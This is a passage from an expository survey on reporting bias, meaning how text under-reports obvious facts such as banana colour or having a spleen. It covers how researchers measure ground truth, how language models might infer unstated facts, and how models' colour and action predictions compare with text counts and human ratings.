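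But the main difficulty is cost, because every thing has to be paired with every feature. Suresh and colleagues had 786 things and about 8,200 features, or about 6.4 million pairs. They paid $1.40 for about 110 judgments, so five judgments on every pair would have cost around $400,000. Earlier researchers kept the cost down by using fewer things and features, or by staying within a few categories. The Leuven norms, for example, include verified features for 129 animals and 166 artefacts.

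### Filling the gaps with language models

Several groups have used language models to list the features of concepts. In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3* (2022), the model wrote the feature lists and produced many more features per concept than people do. *Human-machine cooperation for semantic feature listing* (2023) reported that the leading models of the time often got common-sense questions wrong, and combined their answers with human lists. *Seeing What Tastes Good* used a language model to extend McRae's features to 1,854 concepts, to avoid treating missing features as false.

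Suresh and colleagues took their features from people and used models only to verify them. An open model from Google, Flan-T5, judged every pair that no participant had listed and answered "true" for 534,010 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked those answers, and a pair counted as true only if both models agreed. The average number of features per thing rose from about 20 to about 700. (The 534,010 pairs plus the human features already come to about 700 per thing, so either GPT-4o rejected very few or one of the published figures belongs to a different stage of the process.)

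To test the result, Suresh and colleagues picked 1,424 sets of three things for which the human norms and the completed norms differed on which two were most alike. Participants' choices matched the completed norms 86% of the time. This is good evidence that the new features capture something people know, but it doesn't show that each feature is correct. If the models wrongly accepted just 2% of the false pairings of a thing with a feature, each thing would have about 150 false features, and the overall similarities might still look sensible. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may account for some of the increase.

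Norms like these are riskier for testing language models than for studying people, because the model that generated the answer key and the model being tested were trained on similar text. If both make the same mistake about a fact because people rarely write it down, the mistake will count as a correct answer, and the researcher will miss some of the failures that reporting bias causes.

Checking the models against people reduces this risk only for the pairs that people have judged. Suresh and colleagues evaluated their models on the 6,122 pairs where all the participants agreed, which leaves out the disputed 40%. *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (2023), which ran the same kind of check on the Leuven norms, counted a pair as true only if every rater had said so, so disputed pairs counted as false. Neither check measures how well the models do on features that people seldom write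 about. A researcher could test that directly by having people judge a few hundred pairs with low text counts and comparing their answers with the models'.

### Taking the truth from images

Photographs show a banana's colour whether or not anyone thinks it worth mentioning. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) used this to build the ViComTe dataset, described in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*. They started from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people had labelled the objects and their attributes, and counted how often each noun appeared with each colour, shape and material. They merged similar labels, so that "maroon" and "crimson" became "red". To reduce noise, they kept only pairings that occurred more than five times for colour, more than twice for material and more than once for shape, so some of the shapes rest on very few labels.

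ViComTe divides its nouns into three groups, as Paik and colleagues did, but uses fixed thresholds. A noun belongs to the first group if its most common attribute accounts for more than 80% of its labels, as white does for snow. It belongs to the second if its top four attributes account for more than 90%, and otherwise to the third. ViComTe also covers relative size and which objects appear together in photographs. For relative size, the researchers sorted nouns by hand into five classes from tiny to huge.

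Zhang and colleagues checked the colours from the image labels against CoDa. The average rank correlation with CoDa was 0.64 for the image labels and 0.33 for colours they extracted from Wikipedia. For objects with one typical colour, the most common colour in the image labels matched CoDa's 80% of the time, compared with 36% for Wikipedia.

Some of the mismatches have simple explanations. Blue is the most common colour for penguins in Wikipedia because one species is called the blue penguin. Mice are usually black in Visual Genome because most of those in the photographs are computer mice. CoDa's raters were thinking of the animal. Both datasets are right about the mice they cover, so a researcher has to know which kind her test sentences refer to.

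Image labels can still have reporting bias, because the people who write them also leave out the obvious. In Zhang and colleagues' colour data, objects with one typical colour occurred about 495 times on average, compared with about 2,530 for objects that could be any colour. They took this as a sign of reporting bias, but the difference may partly arise because shirts and cars appear in more photographs than lemons do.

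When nobody labels a banana yellow, either it isn't yellow or nobody thought the colour worth mentioning. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, designed an image classifier to separate these possibilities. For a word such as "yellow" and an image *I*, let *z* be 1 if the image really shows something yellow and 0 if it doesn't, and let *y* be 1 if a person describing the image would use the word. The probability of each value of *y* is

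*h*(*y* | *I*) = *r*(*y* | *z* = 1, *I*) × *v*(*z* = 1 | *I*) + *r*(*y* | *z* = 0, *I*) × *v*(*z* = 0 | *I*).

Here *v* gives the probability that the thing is present or absent, and *r* gives the probability that a person mentions it or not in each case.

Suppose the classifier gives a 95% probability that something yellow is present in a photograph of bananas, and the same for a photograph of a yellow scooter. Suppose also that people mention the yellow of bananas 10% of the time and the yellow of a scooter 80% of the time, and that they say "yellow" 1% of the time when nothing yellow is present. The probability of a mention is then 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0955 for the bananas, and 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.7605 for the scooter. An ordinary classifier trained on captions learns only these two probabilities, so its output would suggest that the bananas probably aren't yellow.

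Splitting *h* into its parts is harder than calculating it. A probability of about 0.095 could also come from an image that is probably not yellow and people who nearly always mention yellow when they see it. The captions alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Misra and colleagues dealt with this by first training the network as though people mention everything they see, and only later letting it learn what they leave out. Presumably the network first learns what yellow looks like from captions that mention it, and can then recognise the colour in bananas.

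They tested the method on COCO, a collection of photographs with both captions and thorough object labels. People mentioned the most under-reported object in captions only about half as often as it appeared. For 73 kinds of object, the new classifier's estimates of presence scored 66.8 on a standard measure of precision, compared with 63.7 for an ordinary classifier trained on captions and 76.3 for one trained on the true labels. But the new classifier's estimates of *mention* scored 66.5 on the same test, so separating presence from mention made very little difference for these objects. The labels don't include colours, so the test doesn't cover the yellow bananas.

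The equation is most useful for studying reporting bias when there is an independent record of what is present, such as COCO's object labels. A researcher can then calculate how often people mention a thing that is there, without relying on a network to estimate whether it is there.

### Choosing a source

The choice of measure depends on the property and on whether the test concerns what is possible, what is typical or how often something happens. For events such as crashes, official records are best if they cover roughly the same places and years as the text. For colours, shapes and materials, ratings and image labels are worth using together where both exist, because a disagreement between them often reveals an ambiguous word or a biased sample. If the two agree only on the order of the colours, the researcher should score a model only on that order.

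For parts and functions, such as having a head or being used for cutting, she needs data in which people have checked, one by one, whether each thing has the feature. Where people disagree, she can keep the share who said yes instead of labeling the feature true or false. For spleens, a zoology reference book or a veterinarian would be a better source, because photographs don't show spleens and many people may not know which animals have one.

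When only volunteered lists are available, a researcher can still use the features people listed as examples of what is true, but should have people check the examples of what is false. A few hundred judgments would usually be enough. At the rates Suresh and colleagues paid, collecting five opinions on each of 500 pairs would cost about $32.

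## How a model can learn a fact that nobody states

A researcher can compare a text count with an independent measure of the truth to show that writers under-report a fact, but a model trained on that text may still have had ways to learn it. Few people write that humans have spleens, yet phrases like "my spleen" and "her spleen" occur 47,216 times in the web data that Gordon and Van Durme searched. Some of these come from the idiom "vent one's spleen", but most imply that somebody has a spleen.

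### Sentences that imply more than they state

Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for everyday knowledge in particular kinds of sentence. One kind contains a presupposition, which is something the speaker takes for granted while making another point. For example, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes that people pay for groceries with money.

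Presuppositions are a good source of information about body parts because people often mention body parts in passing. They are less useful for learning how common something is. "My yacht" presupposes that the speaker has a yacht, just as "my spleen" presupposes that the speaker has a spleen, so a reader needs other sentences to work out that nearly everyone has a spleen and hardly anyone has a yacht.

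A sentence that reports a disconfirmed expectation also reveals what normally happens. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", "but" shows that the writer expected the glass to break and thinks the reader will too. Writers' preference for reporting exceptions normally distorts the counts, but an exception reported in this way also reveals the rule. Statements about timing work the same way. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day. Gordon and Van Durme add that such inferences hold only for people who do the thing at all. For example, a report that a novelist hasn't written a book in years is not evidence that most people write books.

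An implicit denial works in a similar way, without a word like "but" to mark it. "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only if trees usually have them. These sentences are much less useful when a property has many possible values. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils aren't always blue, but doesn't indicate what colour they usually are.

Writers also use ordinary facts to identify individuals. Someone who mentions "the man I met yesterday" implies that people meet men, even though the meeting isn't the point of the sentence. Gordon and Van Durme think that claims learned from such phrases may be more typical of life than claims learned from direct assertions. But reporting bias affects these phrases too, since "plane that crashed" appears in text much more often than "plane that landed".

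### Testing disconfirmed expectations

In 2011, Gordon and Lenhart Schubert tried to extract rules automatically from sentences that express disconfirmed expectations, but found that such sentences were too rare to yield much. Shwartz and Choi thought a neural language model might overcome this shortage, because it can score how natural a sentence is even if nobody has written it.

Shwartz and Choi tested this on COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a set of questions about causes and effects. In one question, a girl found a bug in her cereal, and the two possible effects are that she lost her appetite or that she poured milk in the bowl. In the basic version of the test, they joined the event to each effect with words such as "as a result" and chose the effect whose statement the model scored as more plausible. In the extended version, they added statements such as "Yet, somehow she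 did not lose her appetite". If the model scores that sentence as plausible, it presumably treats losing one's appetite as the expected result, so the sentence counts in favour of that answer.

| Model | Basic version | With disconfirmed expectations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 59% | 56% |
| GPT-2, small | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-2 XL | 61% | 60% |
| XLNet, small | 55% | 49% |
| XLNet, large | 43% | 42% |

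Adding the statements lowered accuracy for four of the five models. Shwartz and Choi attribute the drop to the models' insensitivity to negation. For example, one model gave a good score to a statement that the cook's eyes surprisingly stayed dry after someone ran out of onions. Onions are associated with watering eyes, but running out of onions is no reason to expect tears.

Three of the five changes are only one percentage point, and the basic version was already close to the 55% that always guessing the majority answer would score. The models date from 2018 and 2019, and models have become far better at causal questions and negation since then. The experiment also tests whether a finished model can judge disconfirmed expectations, not whether it learns from them in training. A model that ignores the "not" in "it didn't break" would still learn to connect dropping a glass with breaking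 it, which happens to be correct. Ignoring negation would do more harm with a sentence like "penguins can't fly", where the negative statement is generally true.

### Inference from similar things

A model can also learn about one thing from text about another. *Words and Worlds Both* (2025) gives the example of "apple" and "peach", which a model may come to relate because each appears near words like "sweet", "juicy" and "round", even if the two rarely appear together.

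Suppose a model's training text often mentions that oranges and lemons grow on trees, but never states or presupposes that clementines do. It does describe people peeling clementines, squeezing them and buying them next to the oranges. Because the model has to predict similar words around "clementine" and "orange", training tends to give the two words similar representations. The model computes its predictions from those representations, so it will probably also predict "trees" in a sentence about where clementines grow.

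A model may learn about appearance this way too. Griffin, Wahab and Newell (2013) propose in *Distributional Learning of Appearance* that words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts. If so, a model could learn from text alone that a crow looks more like a raven than like a swan.

But similar things can differ in the property a researcher wants to test. Lemons and limes appear in many of the same recipes but have different colours. Colour words are also similar to each other, which makes the problem worse. Shwartz and Choi suspected that BERT and RoBERTa learned associations between objects and their properties by combining many contexts, and so confused values that are close in meaning but mutually exclusive. Such a model might learn that bananas have a colour but not whether it is green or yellow.

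Knowing what kind of thing something is can help a program judge how common it is when text rarely mentions it. Later work on Knext, the program that found eyes 600 times as often as spleens, added a rule that if some members of a class have a certain body part, nearly all of them do. With this rule, a few mentions of people's spleens are enough to conclude that nearly everyone has one. A language model has no such rule written into it, but it might learn the pattern from hearts, livers and other organs that people mention more often.

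Some evidence suggests that current text-only models have learned visual similarities. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave image captions to Qwen3 models trained only on text, and gave the matching pictures to a model trained only on images. They measured how far each language model agreed with the image model on which items were most alike. Agreement rose when they told the language model to imagine seeing what the caption described and let it write a continuation. When the largest model was given only the name of a Thai-style fried rice dish, it placed the dish near captions about a skink and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to imagine seeing the dish, it wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the dish's closest neighbours became other foods.

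The effect was absent when the researchers used the model's representation of the caption alone, before it had written anything. So a probe that reads only this first representation could easily miss the model's visual knowledge.

### Omission as evidence

If writers leave out what readers will assume, their omissions are evidence. Gordon and Van Durme describe work at Oregon State University that uses this to learn general rules from incomplete reports. Writers who mention that someone is a Canadian citizen usually don't add that she was born in Canada, but they are likely to mention it if she was born in Egypt.

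Suppose that a corpus describes 1,000 Canadian citizens. It gives a foreign birthplace for 40 of them, a Canadian birthplace for 10, and no birthplace for the other 950. Among the people with a stated birthplace, 80% were born abroad. But if writers always mention a foreign birthplace, the other 950 must all have been born in Canada, so 96% of the citizens were born there. If writers mention only half of foreign birthplaces, 80 of the citizens were born abroad and 92% were born in Canada.

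The correction therefore depends on knowing how often writers mention an exception when there is one. It also works best when there are only two possibilities. If writers seldom give a colour for bananas, a reader could infer that bananas probably have a typical colour, but not which one. "Yellow banana" is uncommon because the colour is obvious, and "purple banana" is uncommon because hardly any bananas are purple.

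*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) turns the argument from omission into a theorem about entailment. One sentence entails another when the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Someone who has just said the first has no reason to say the second, so the pair should be rare in text.

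They assume that each text *z* comes from a speaker with beliefs *w*, who produces it with probability

P(*z* | *w*) ∝ exp(α *I*(*z*; *w*) − *c*(*z*)).

Here *I* is how much the text tells a listener about *w*, *c* is the cost of producing it (its length, for instance), and α is how much weight the speaker gives to being informative. The listener absorbs everything the first time, so repeating something adds no information. For such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

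P(*x*, *y*) / P(*x*, end) = P(*y*, *y*) / P(*y*, end),

where P(*x*, *y*) is the probability of a text that starts with *x* followed by *y*, and P(*x*, end) is the probability of a text that consists of *x* alone. The left side compares saying *y* after *x* with stopping. If *x* entails *y*, neither adds any information, so the ratio depends only on the cost of saying *y*. The right side measures that cost directly, by comparing saying *y* twice with saying it once.

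For example, suppose speakers add "I have a cat" after "I have two cats" once for every 1,000 times they stop there, and repeat "I have a cat" equally rarely. The two sides are equal, so the test correctly finds an entailment. "One is orange", by contrast, adds new information. If speakers say it after "I have two cats" once for every 10 times they stop, but repeat it only once for every 1,000, the left side is 100 times the right, and the test finds no entailment.

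The theorem shows that leaving things out can preserve information about meaning, but it assumes exact probabilities. For sentences of four words, estimating them by counting would take about 10 billion training sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. For ten words it would take about 10 million times as much, because each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21. A model that generalises might need less. In an artificial language with three possible worlds and a handful of utterances, a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two was better than raw counts at separating entailments from other pairs. But Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen doubted that the neural models of 2022 would manage this with real English, partly because people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row.

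Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Across several standard collections of sentence pairs, the test picked out entailments better than chance, but in the wrong direction, because entailed sentences were generally more probable than the theory predicts. The original direction worked better for a few constructions, such as sentences with "and" or "or". Models that were better at predicting text generally did better on the reversed test.

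Merrill, Wu and colleagues then looked for redundancy in real text. They took groups of six consecutive sentences and used two classifiers and a manual check to find cases where the first five entailed the sixth. They found this in 0.24% of groups from Wikipedia and 1.88% of groups from a collection of news articles, but estimated that their idealised speaker would write a redundant sentence less than once in 20,000. About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. In one review, a customer who complained of finding a lemon in a beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon."

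They suggest that the reversal comes from conclusions, which are more worth saying when the sentences before them make them easier to understand. Their account doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently, and they accept that errors in the models' probabilities could also be responsible.

So people do not avoid redundancy as strictly as the simple argument from omission requires. This probably makes little difference to the most obvious facts, because people repeat themselves when summing up a case they have made, such as a reviewer's opinion of the oysters, and they don't make a case for the waiter having two legs. An erratum to the 2022 proof matters more for reporting bias. The test can also indicate an entailment when the second sentence nearly contradicts the first, because entailed and nearly contradictory sentences are both rare continuations. The purple banana example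 raises the same difficulty.

### What people learn from language alone

People who are blind from birth show how much a learner can find out about appearance without sight. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. The tasks included ranking animals by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour.

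This is surprising if blind people learn mainly by remembering what others tell them, because colour was the property sighted people found easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer appearance from an animal's kind and habitat. For example, a bat can be inferred to have a mammal's texture and a bird's shape. Such inferences can't settle every comparison. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) points out that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

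Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied in 2019 that patterns in how words occur together could also supply this knowledge. They showed that similarities between animal names, computed from text, were related to the participants' judgments about appearance. Kim and colleagues answered that inference is still central for both people and such models. The disagreement is partly about what to call inference. If a network represents "bat" as similar to mammals in some respects and birds in others, it might reach the same conclusion as someone reasoning about kinds, and we could not tell from the animals' names alone whether it had relied on similarity or on such reasoning.

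Blind people know colours better when others have reason to tell them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables, though a few did not. The blind participants did not use colour when sorting the same foods into groups. A person can therefore know a food's colour when asked but not use that knowledge in another task.

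Blind people also understand which sorts of thing have a consistent colour. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*, researchers described unfamiliar objects, such as a spiky green gem and a triangular yellow gadget, and asked how likely another one was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same answers. This knowledge is about colour in general, so it carries over to new objects.

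These results probably overstate what text alone can teach. Blind people can touch a dog, handle a toy elephant and ask a question when something puzzles them. Most have also spent their lives with sighted people who know what a blind person can't see and can describe it. People writing for the web have little reason to describe what a banana looks like, because they assume their readers have seen one.

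Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky reported in 2020, in *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, that parents' descriptions of things emphasise unusual features, much as writing does. But a sighted child who hears about a purple carrot can also look at the orange ones in the kitchen. A text-only model has to infer the usual colour from other text, or from the fact that somebody thought purple worth mentioning.

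### Piecing together scattered hints

In the examples so far, a single sentence or a pair of similar words has been enough to imply the missing fact. Sometimes the evidence is spread over many documents, none of which is enough by itself. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can combine such evidence.

Researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on the distances and directions between known cities and five hidden ones, which were identified only by invented names such as "City 50337". Each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples. One distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one, and several distances narrow it down to a single place, which for City 50337 is Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't simply pick a close neighbour.

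When the researchers then asked which city the name stood for, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time. They also did well on multiple-choice questions about local food, which the extra training had never mentioned. GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the same documents in its prompt instead of training it on them. This suggests the trained models had worked out the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and working it out when asked.

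Another of their experiments is more relevant to reporting bias, which distorts frequencies. They trained models on individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models weren't very accurate at stating the coin's bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave more probability to "0.8". The researchers could use this to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

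But the coin data had no reporting bias, because it included flips regardless of how they landed. Suppose instead that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and that people report every tails but only one heads in five. Out of 100 flips, they report 14 heads and 30 tails, so heads make up only 32% of the reports. More reports would only make a model more confident of the wrong figure, unless it had some other way to learn what people leave out.

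The experiments also made the task easier than ordinary training does, because almost every example was relevant and an invented name linked them. Even so, the results varied considerably, and models did poorly on more complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers compared them, but the researchers could not tell how much of the difference was due to size.

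Later work suggests that some of these inferences are simpler than they look. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the cities and functions tasks, among others, with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They found that the extra training often amounted to adding nearly the same vector to the model's representations each time. Training such a vector directly, without changing the rest of the model, worked about as well. They propose that the model already had a representation of the concept, and that training moved the model's representation of the invented name towards it. On this account, the model in the cities task learns that City 50337 is Paris, and everything it gets right about food and language comes from what it already knew about Paris. This kind of learning is useful when text hints at something familiar under an unfamiliar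 name, but it is weaker evidence that a model could build up a fact about spleens if it had never learned anything like it.

Models can also connect things that have nothing to do with each other. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained five open models on where fictitious people lived and on what language a fifth of those people spoke. The models then inferred the language of the others. When the researchers paired facts at random, for instance by making everyone from one country use the same programming language, the models usually extended that pattern too. With ten possible answers ranked from 0 (the top) to 9, guessing would place the right one at 4.5 on average. The models' average was between 0 and 0.13 for real pairs of city and language, and below 2 in all but one case for three kinds of invented pair.

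This readiness to generalise helps when the cases in the text are typical, but misleads when writers chose them for being unusual. Gordon and Van Durme mention an old example from Cyc, a large hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge. It once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it had information about from that period were famous.

In other recent experiments, models drew broad conclusions from narrow hints. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes one in which training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it behave as if it were living in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses evidence that models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable in training. But a reliable source can still be selective, as when a newspaper reports every crash accurately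 and never mentions a safe landing. If models can also learn which sources are selective, they might rely less on newspapers when judging how often planes crash.

### Which unstated facts a model should be able to learn

Facts that people rely on while writing about something else should be the easiest to learn. These include the parts of the body, what people use money for and what usually happens to a dropped glass. Even the basic facts that Gordon and Van Durme thought people never state may leave traces in text about other things. Nobody needs to write that a person can't be in two places at once, but a character who is in Paris in one sentence seldom opens a door in London in the next. Learning this fact would help a model predict stories.

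A model should also be able to infer facts that hold for a whole kind, if it has read enough about other members of that kind. For example, it can work out that an unfamiliar land mammal has legs. It will have more trouble with properties that vary within the kind, such as whether a bear is larger than a cow or a particular fruit is yellow or green, unless some text gives the answer or a strong hint.

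Proportions are even harder to learn. Gordon and Van Durme found "brown hair" 594,997 times in the web data and "red hair" 382,989 times, although red hair is far rarer. A model trained on remarks about how unusual red hair is would learn that brown hair is more common, but would have only a rough idea by how much. For a better estimate, it would need published figures or a good idea of how much more readily people mention red hair than brown hair.

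Text may also contain no hint of a fact. If a caption says "a cat and a dog" and nothing else in it depends on which animal is on the left, a model cannot infer their positions from the caption. A model might also be unable to learn a general fact that has no bearing on anything people write about.

Before blaming missing text for a failed probe, a researcher should therefore search for sentences that imply the fact as well as sentences that state it. For spleens, she could look for "removed his spleen" and "living without a spleen". She should also check what answer a model would produce by generalizing from similar things. If generalizing from dozens of familiar organs would give the right answer and the probe still fails, missing text is an unlikely explanation. It is much more plausible when no text implies the fact and generalizing from similar things would give the wrong answer.

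## Comparing a model's answers with text counts and with people

With text counts and an independent measure of the truth, a researcher can prompt a model and see which of the two its answers resemble. Suppose people say that bananas are yellow 80% of the time and green 20% of the time, and these figures are reversed in a corpus. The table shows how four imaginary models might divide their probability among eleven colours. The last two columns give the share of each model's probability that would have to move to match people's answers or the corpus.

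| | Yellow | Green | Other colours | Distance from people | Distance from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 25% | 75% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| Model C | 5% | 95% | 0% | 75% | 15% |
| Model D | 9% | 9% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Model A has overcome most of the reporting bias, and model B roughly reproduces it. Models C and D are both further from people's answers than the text is (60%), so both count as amplification. But only C exaggerates the error in the text. D gives every colour the same probability, perhaps because it learned nothing about bananas or because the prompt didn't suit it. A researcher who measured only the distance from people's answers might attribute both results to the text.

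The comparison is useful only where text counts and people's answers differ. If both give green as the colour of spinach, a model that copies text and a model that has learned the actual colour will give the same answer. The model should also have learned from text alone. If its training included photographs of bananas, it may have learned their colour from those, and its success doesn't show what can be learned from text. The models below are text-only unless stated otherwise.

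### Breathing, blinking and dying

In 2020, Shwartz and Choi made this comparison for things that people do or that happen to them, from blinking and eating to being arrested and dying. They counted verbs after "person is" in Google's web data, or after "person" if the longer phrase didn't occur, and compared the counts with US statistics on how often these things happen in a lifetime. They then gave BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 openings such as "The person is" and "All people", and kept each verb's highest score.

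The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far each distribution is from the real frequencies. It is zero when two distributions match and has no upper limit. The text counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77, so all three models were further from the real frequencies than the text was, though RoBERTa only slightly.

The models did better than the counts on some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, and worse on others, such as thinking and breathing. Dying had an even higher share in the models' answers than in the text. Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimated dying because it trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which trained on web text, overestimated newsworthy events such as murders and arrests.

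These divergences are weak evidence of amplification. People breathe and blink millions of times a year, so a few constant actions make up nearly all of the real distribution, and a model's overall score can depend heavily on its results for those few. The text counts also came from a different corpus than the ones the models trained on.

GPT-2's figure is especially doubtful. Its published top ten verbs are the same for "The person" and "The person is", with identical scores, and the list begins with "let", "see" and "make". Hardly anyone writes "the person is see", so these scores are probably a poor measure of how often GPT-2 predicts that people do each action.

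Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that a model's scores don't represent frequencies, although researchers often use them as a rough measure of plausibility. A prompt like "The person is" mostly measures what people write, so the test shows only that the models tend to choose newsworthy completions. It doesn't show how a model would answer if asked how many times a day people breathe.

The answer can also depend on how the researcher selects words from the model's predictions. Shwartz and Choi had GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, continue a story in which a man turns on a faucet. It generated a continuation in which the water in the bathtub began to flow under one selection method, and one in which the man's blood was sprayed everywhere under another.

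### Colours in small models

Paik and colleagues ran the comparison on colours in 2021 with 14 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, and eight versions of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. They gave each model sentences such as "Most bananas are" followed by a blank, and ranked the eleven basic colours by the probability the model assigned to each. They then compared these rankings with people's ratings in CoDa and with the counts from Google's scanned books.

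In the table below, 100 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Each figure is the average of Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations. The models' figures are averages for the best GPT-2, the best RoBERTa and the best ALBERT.

| Objects | Text counts and people | Models and people | Models and text counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical colour | 38.5 | 40.1 | 63.0 |
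| Several typical colours | 42.6 | 42.2 | 63.1 |
| Any colour | 38.9 | 42.9 | 63.4 |

The models' answers agreed much more with the text counts than with people's ratings, as model B's do. Paik and colleagues tried several prompts for each object and kept the one whose answers best matched people's ratings. That should have raised the agreement with people, so the true gap may be larger. But "black" and "white" are common before many kinds of nouns, so a model that simply ranked common colour words higher would partly agree with the text counts for any object, whatever it had learned about that object.

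Across all 14 models, the average amplification was 5.23% for objects with one typical colour and 6.26% for objects with several. For objects that could be any colour, the models were 0.21% closer to people than the counts were. These percentages are points on the 100-point scale, so an amplification of 5.23% means that agreement with people was 38.5 for the text counts and about 33 for the average model.

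That average hides large differences between models. On one-colour objects, the smallest model in ALBERT's second release scored 19.5 points lower than the text counts on Spearman's correlation, while the larger RoBERTa scored 7.2 points higher. The best models in the table did about as well as the counts or slightly better. So most of the amplification comes from weak models, and some of these may be more like model D, which has learned little, than like model C, which exaggerates.

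Paik and colleagues also conclude that reporting bias affects one-colour objects most, because the models agreed least with people about them. But the difference is small, at 40.1 compared with 42.9 for objects that could be any colour. Agreement varied a lot between objects, with a standard deviation of about 22 in both groups. With 198 objects in one group and 115 in the other, the standard error of the difference is

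√(22.3² / 198 + 22.5² / 115) ≈ 2.6.

The difference of 2.8 is about one standard error. If the two groups were really the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large about three times in ten.

The choice of measure also affects how the groups compare. A rank correlation scores the order of all eleven colours, including whether purple is rarer than grey, even for a lemon, which has only one colour that matters. This could lower the scores of one-colour objects for reasons unrelated to reporting bias. Counting how often the model ranks the right colour first could instead lower the scores of objects like shirts, because people's top colour for a shirt is nearly arbitrary. A measure of distance between whole distributions favours the shirt, since a model that spreads its probability evenly will be roughly right about it.

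Comparing a model with the text counts on the same objects is safer. Relative to the counts, the best models gained 1.6 points on one-colour objects and 4.0 on any-colour objects, but lost 0.4 on objects with several colours. These results give very little support to the claim that small models do worse on one-colour objects because writers mention their colours less often. The evidence that writers mention these colours less often is much stronger.

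### Whether larger models do better

If small models mostly repeat the patterns in text, larger ones might repeat them more closely or might learn to correct for them. Zhang and colleagues tested models on colours, shapes and materials in 2022 and concluded that making a model larger does not help. The larger of the two BERT models has about three times as many parameters as the smaller. The results for each are the percentage of objects for which the model's first choice matched the most common label in ViComTe.

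| | Colour | Shape | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, ordinary prompts | 11.7% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| Larger BERT, ordinary prompts | 30.3% | 28.4% | 35.7% |
| Smaller BERT, tuned prompts | 47.4% | 76.1% | 45.2% |
| Larger BERT, tuned prompts | 30.3% | 78.4% | 53.3% |

Zhang and colleagues adjusted vectors in the tuned prompts on four-fifths of the data to get better answers. This is extra training, so the results in the lower half of the table aren't from prompt tests in the strict sense.

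The larger BERT did better than the smaller one in every comparison except colour with tuned prompts. In that case, the larger model's score, its correlation with the image labels and the spread of that correlation are all identical to the figures before tuning. Either the tuning had no effect or someone copied the figures into the wrong row. Zhang and colleagues also found that a larger version of Oscar was often no better than a smaller one, but Oscar trained on images as well as text. Their results suggest that size helps text-only models a little, at least over this narrow range.

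The shape scores show how hard it is to interpret a failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller BERT scored only 6.7% because writers seldom mention shapes, and they found fewer mentions of shapes than of colours or materials in Wikipedia. But with a tuned prompt, the same model scored 76.1% on objects that weren't used in the tuning. A better prompt could not have supplied information that the model lacked, although it could have raised the score by making the model always favour one shape, if enough of the objects have that shape.

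The wording also affected scores on physical size. The smaller BERT scored 80.0% on prompts that used "is larger than" to compare two things and 67.1% on prompts that used "is smaller than". Both wordings test the same knowledge, so at least some of the errors came from how the model handled the sentence.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a BERT from scratch only on the text of image captions. Its answers about colours matched people's more closely than the ordinary BERT's did, but less closely than those of Oscar, which was trained on captions and pictures together. So captions can give a model some facts about appearance that other writing tends to leave out.

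#### GPT-3 and PaLM

Also in 2022, Liu and colleagues gave the CoDa colour test to much larger models. Their prompt began "It is known that most bananas have the color", with "bananas" replaced by each object's name, and they compared the probabilities of the eleven colours as the next word. Another version of the prompt started with five other objects and their colours. The table shows how often each model's first choice was right for objects with one typical colour. The text counts were right for 43.9% of these objects.

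| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
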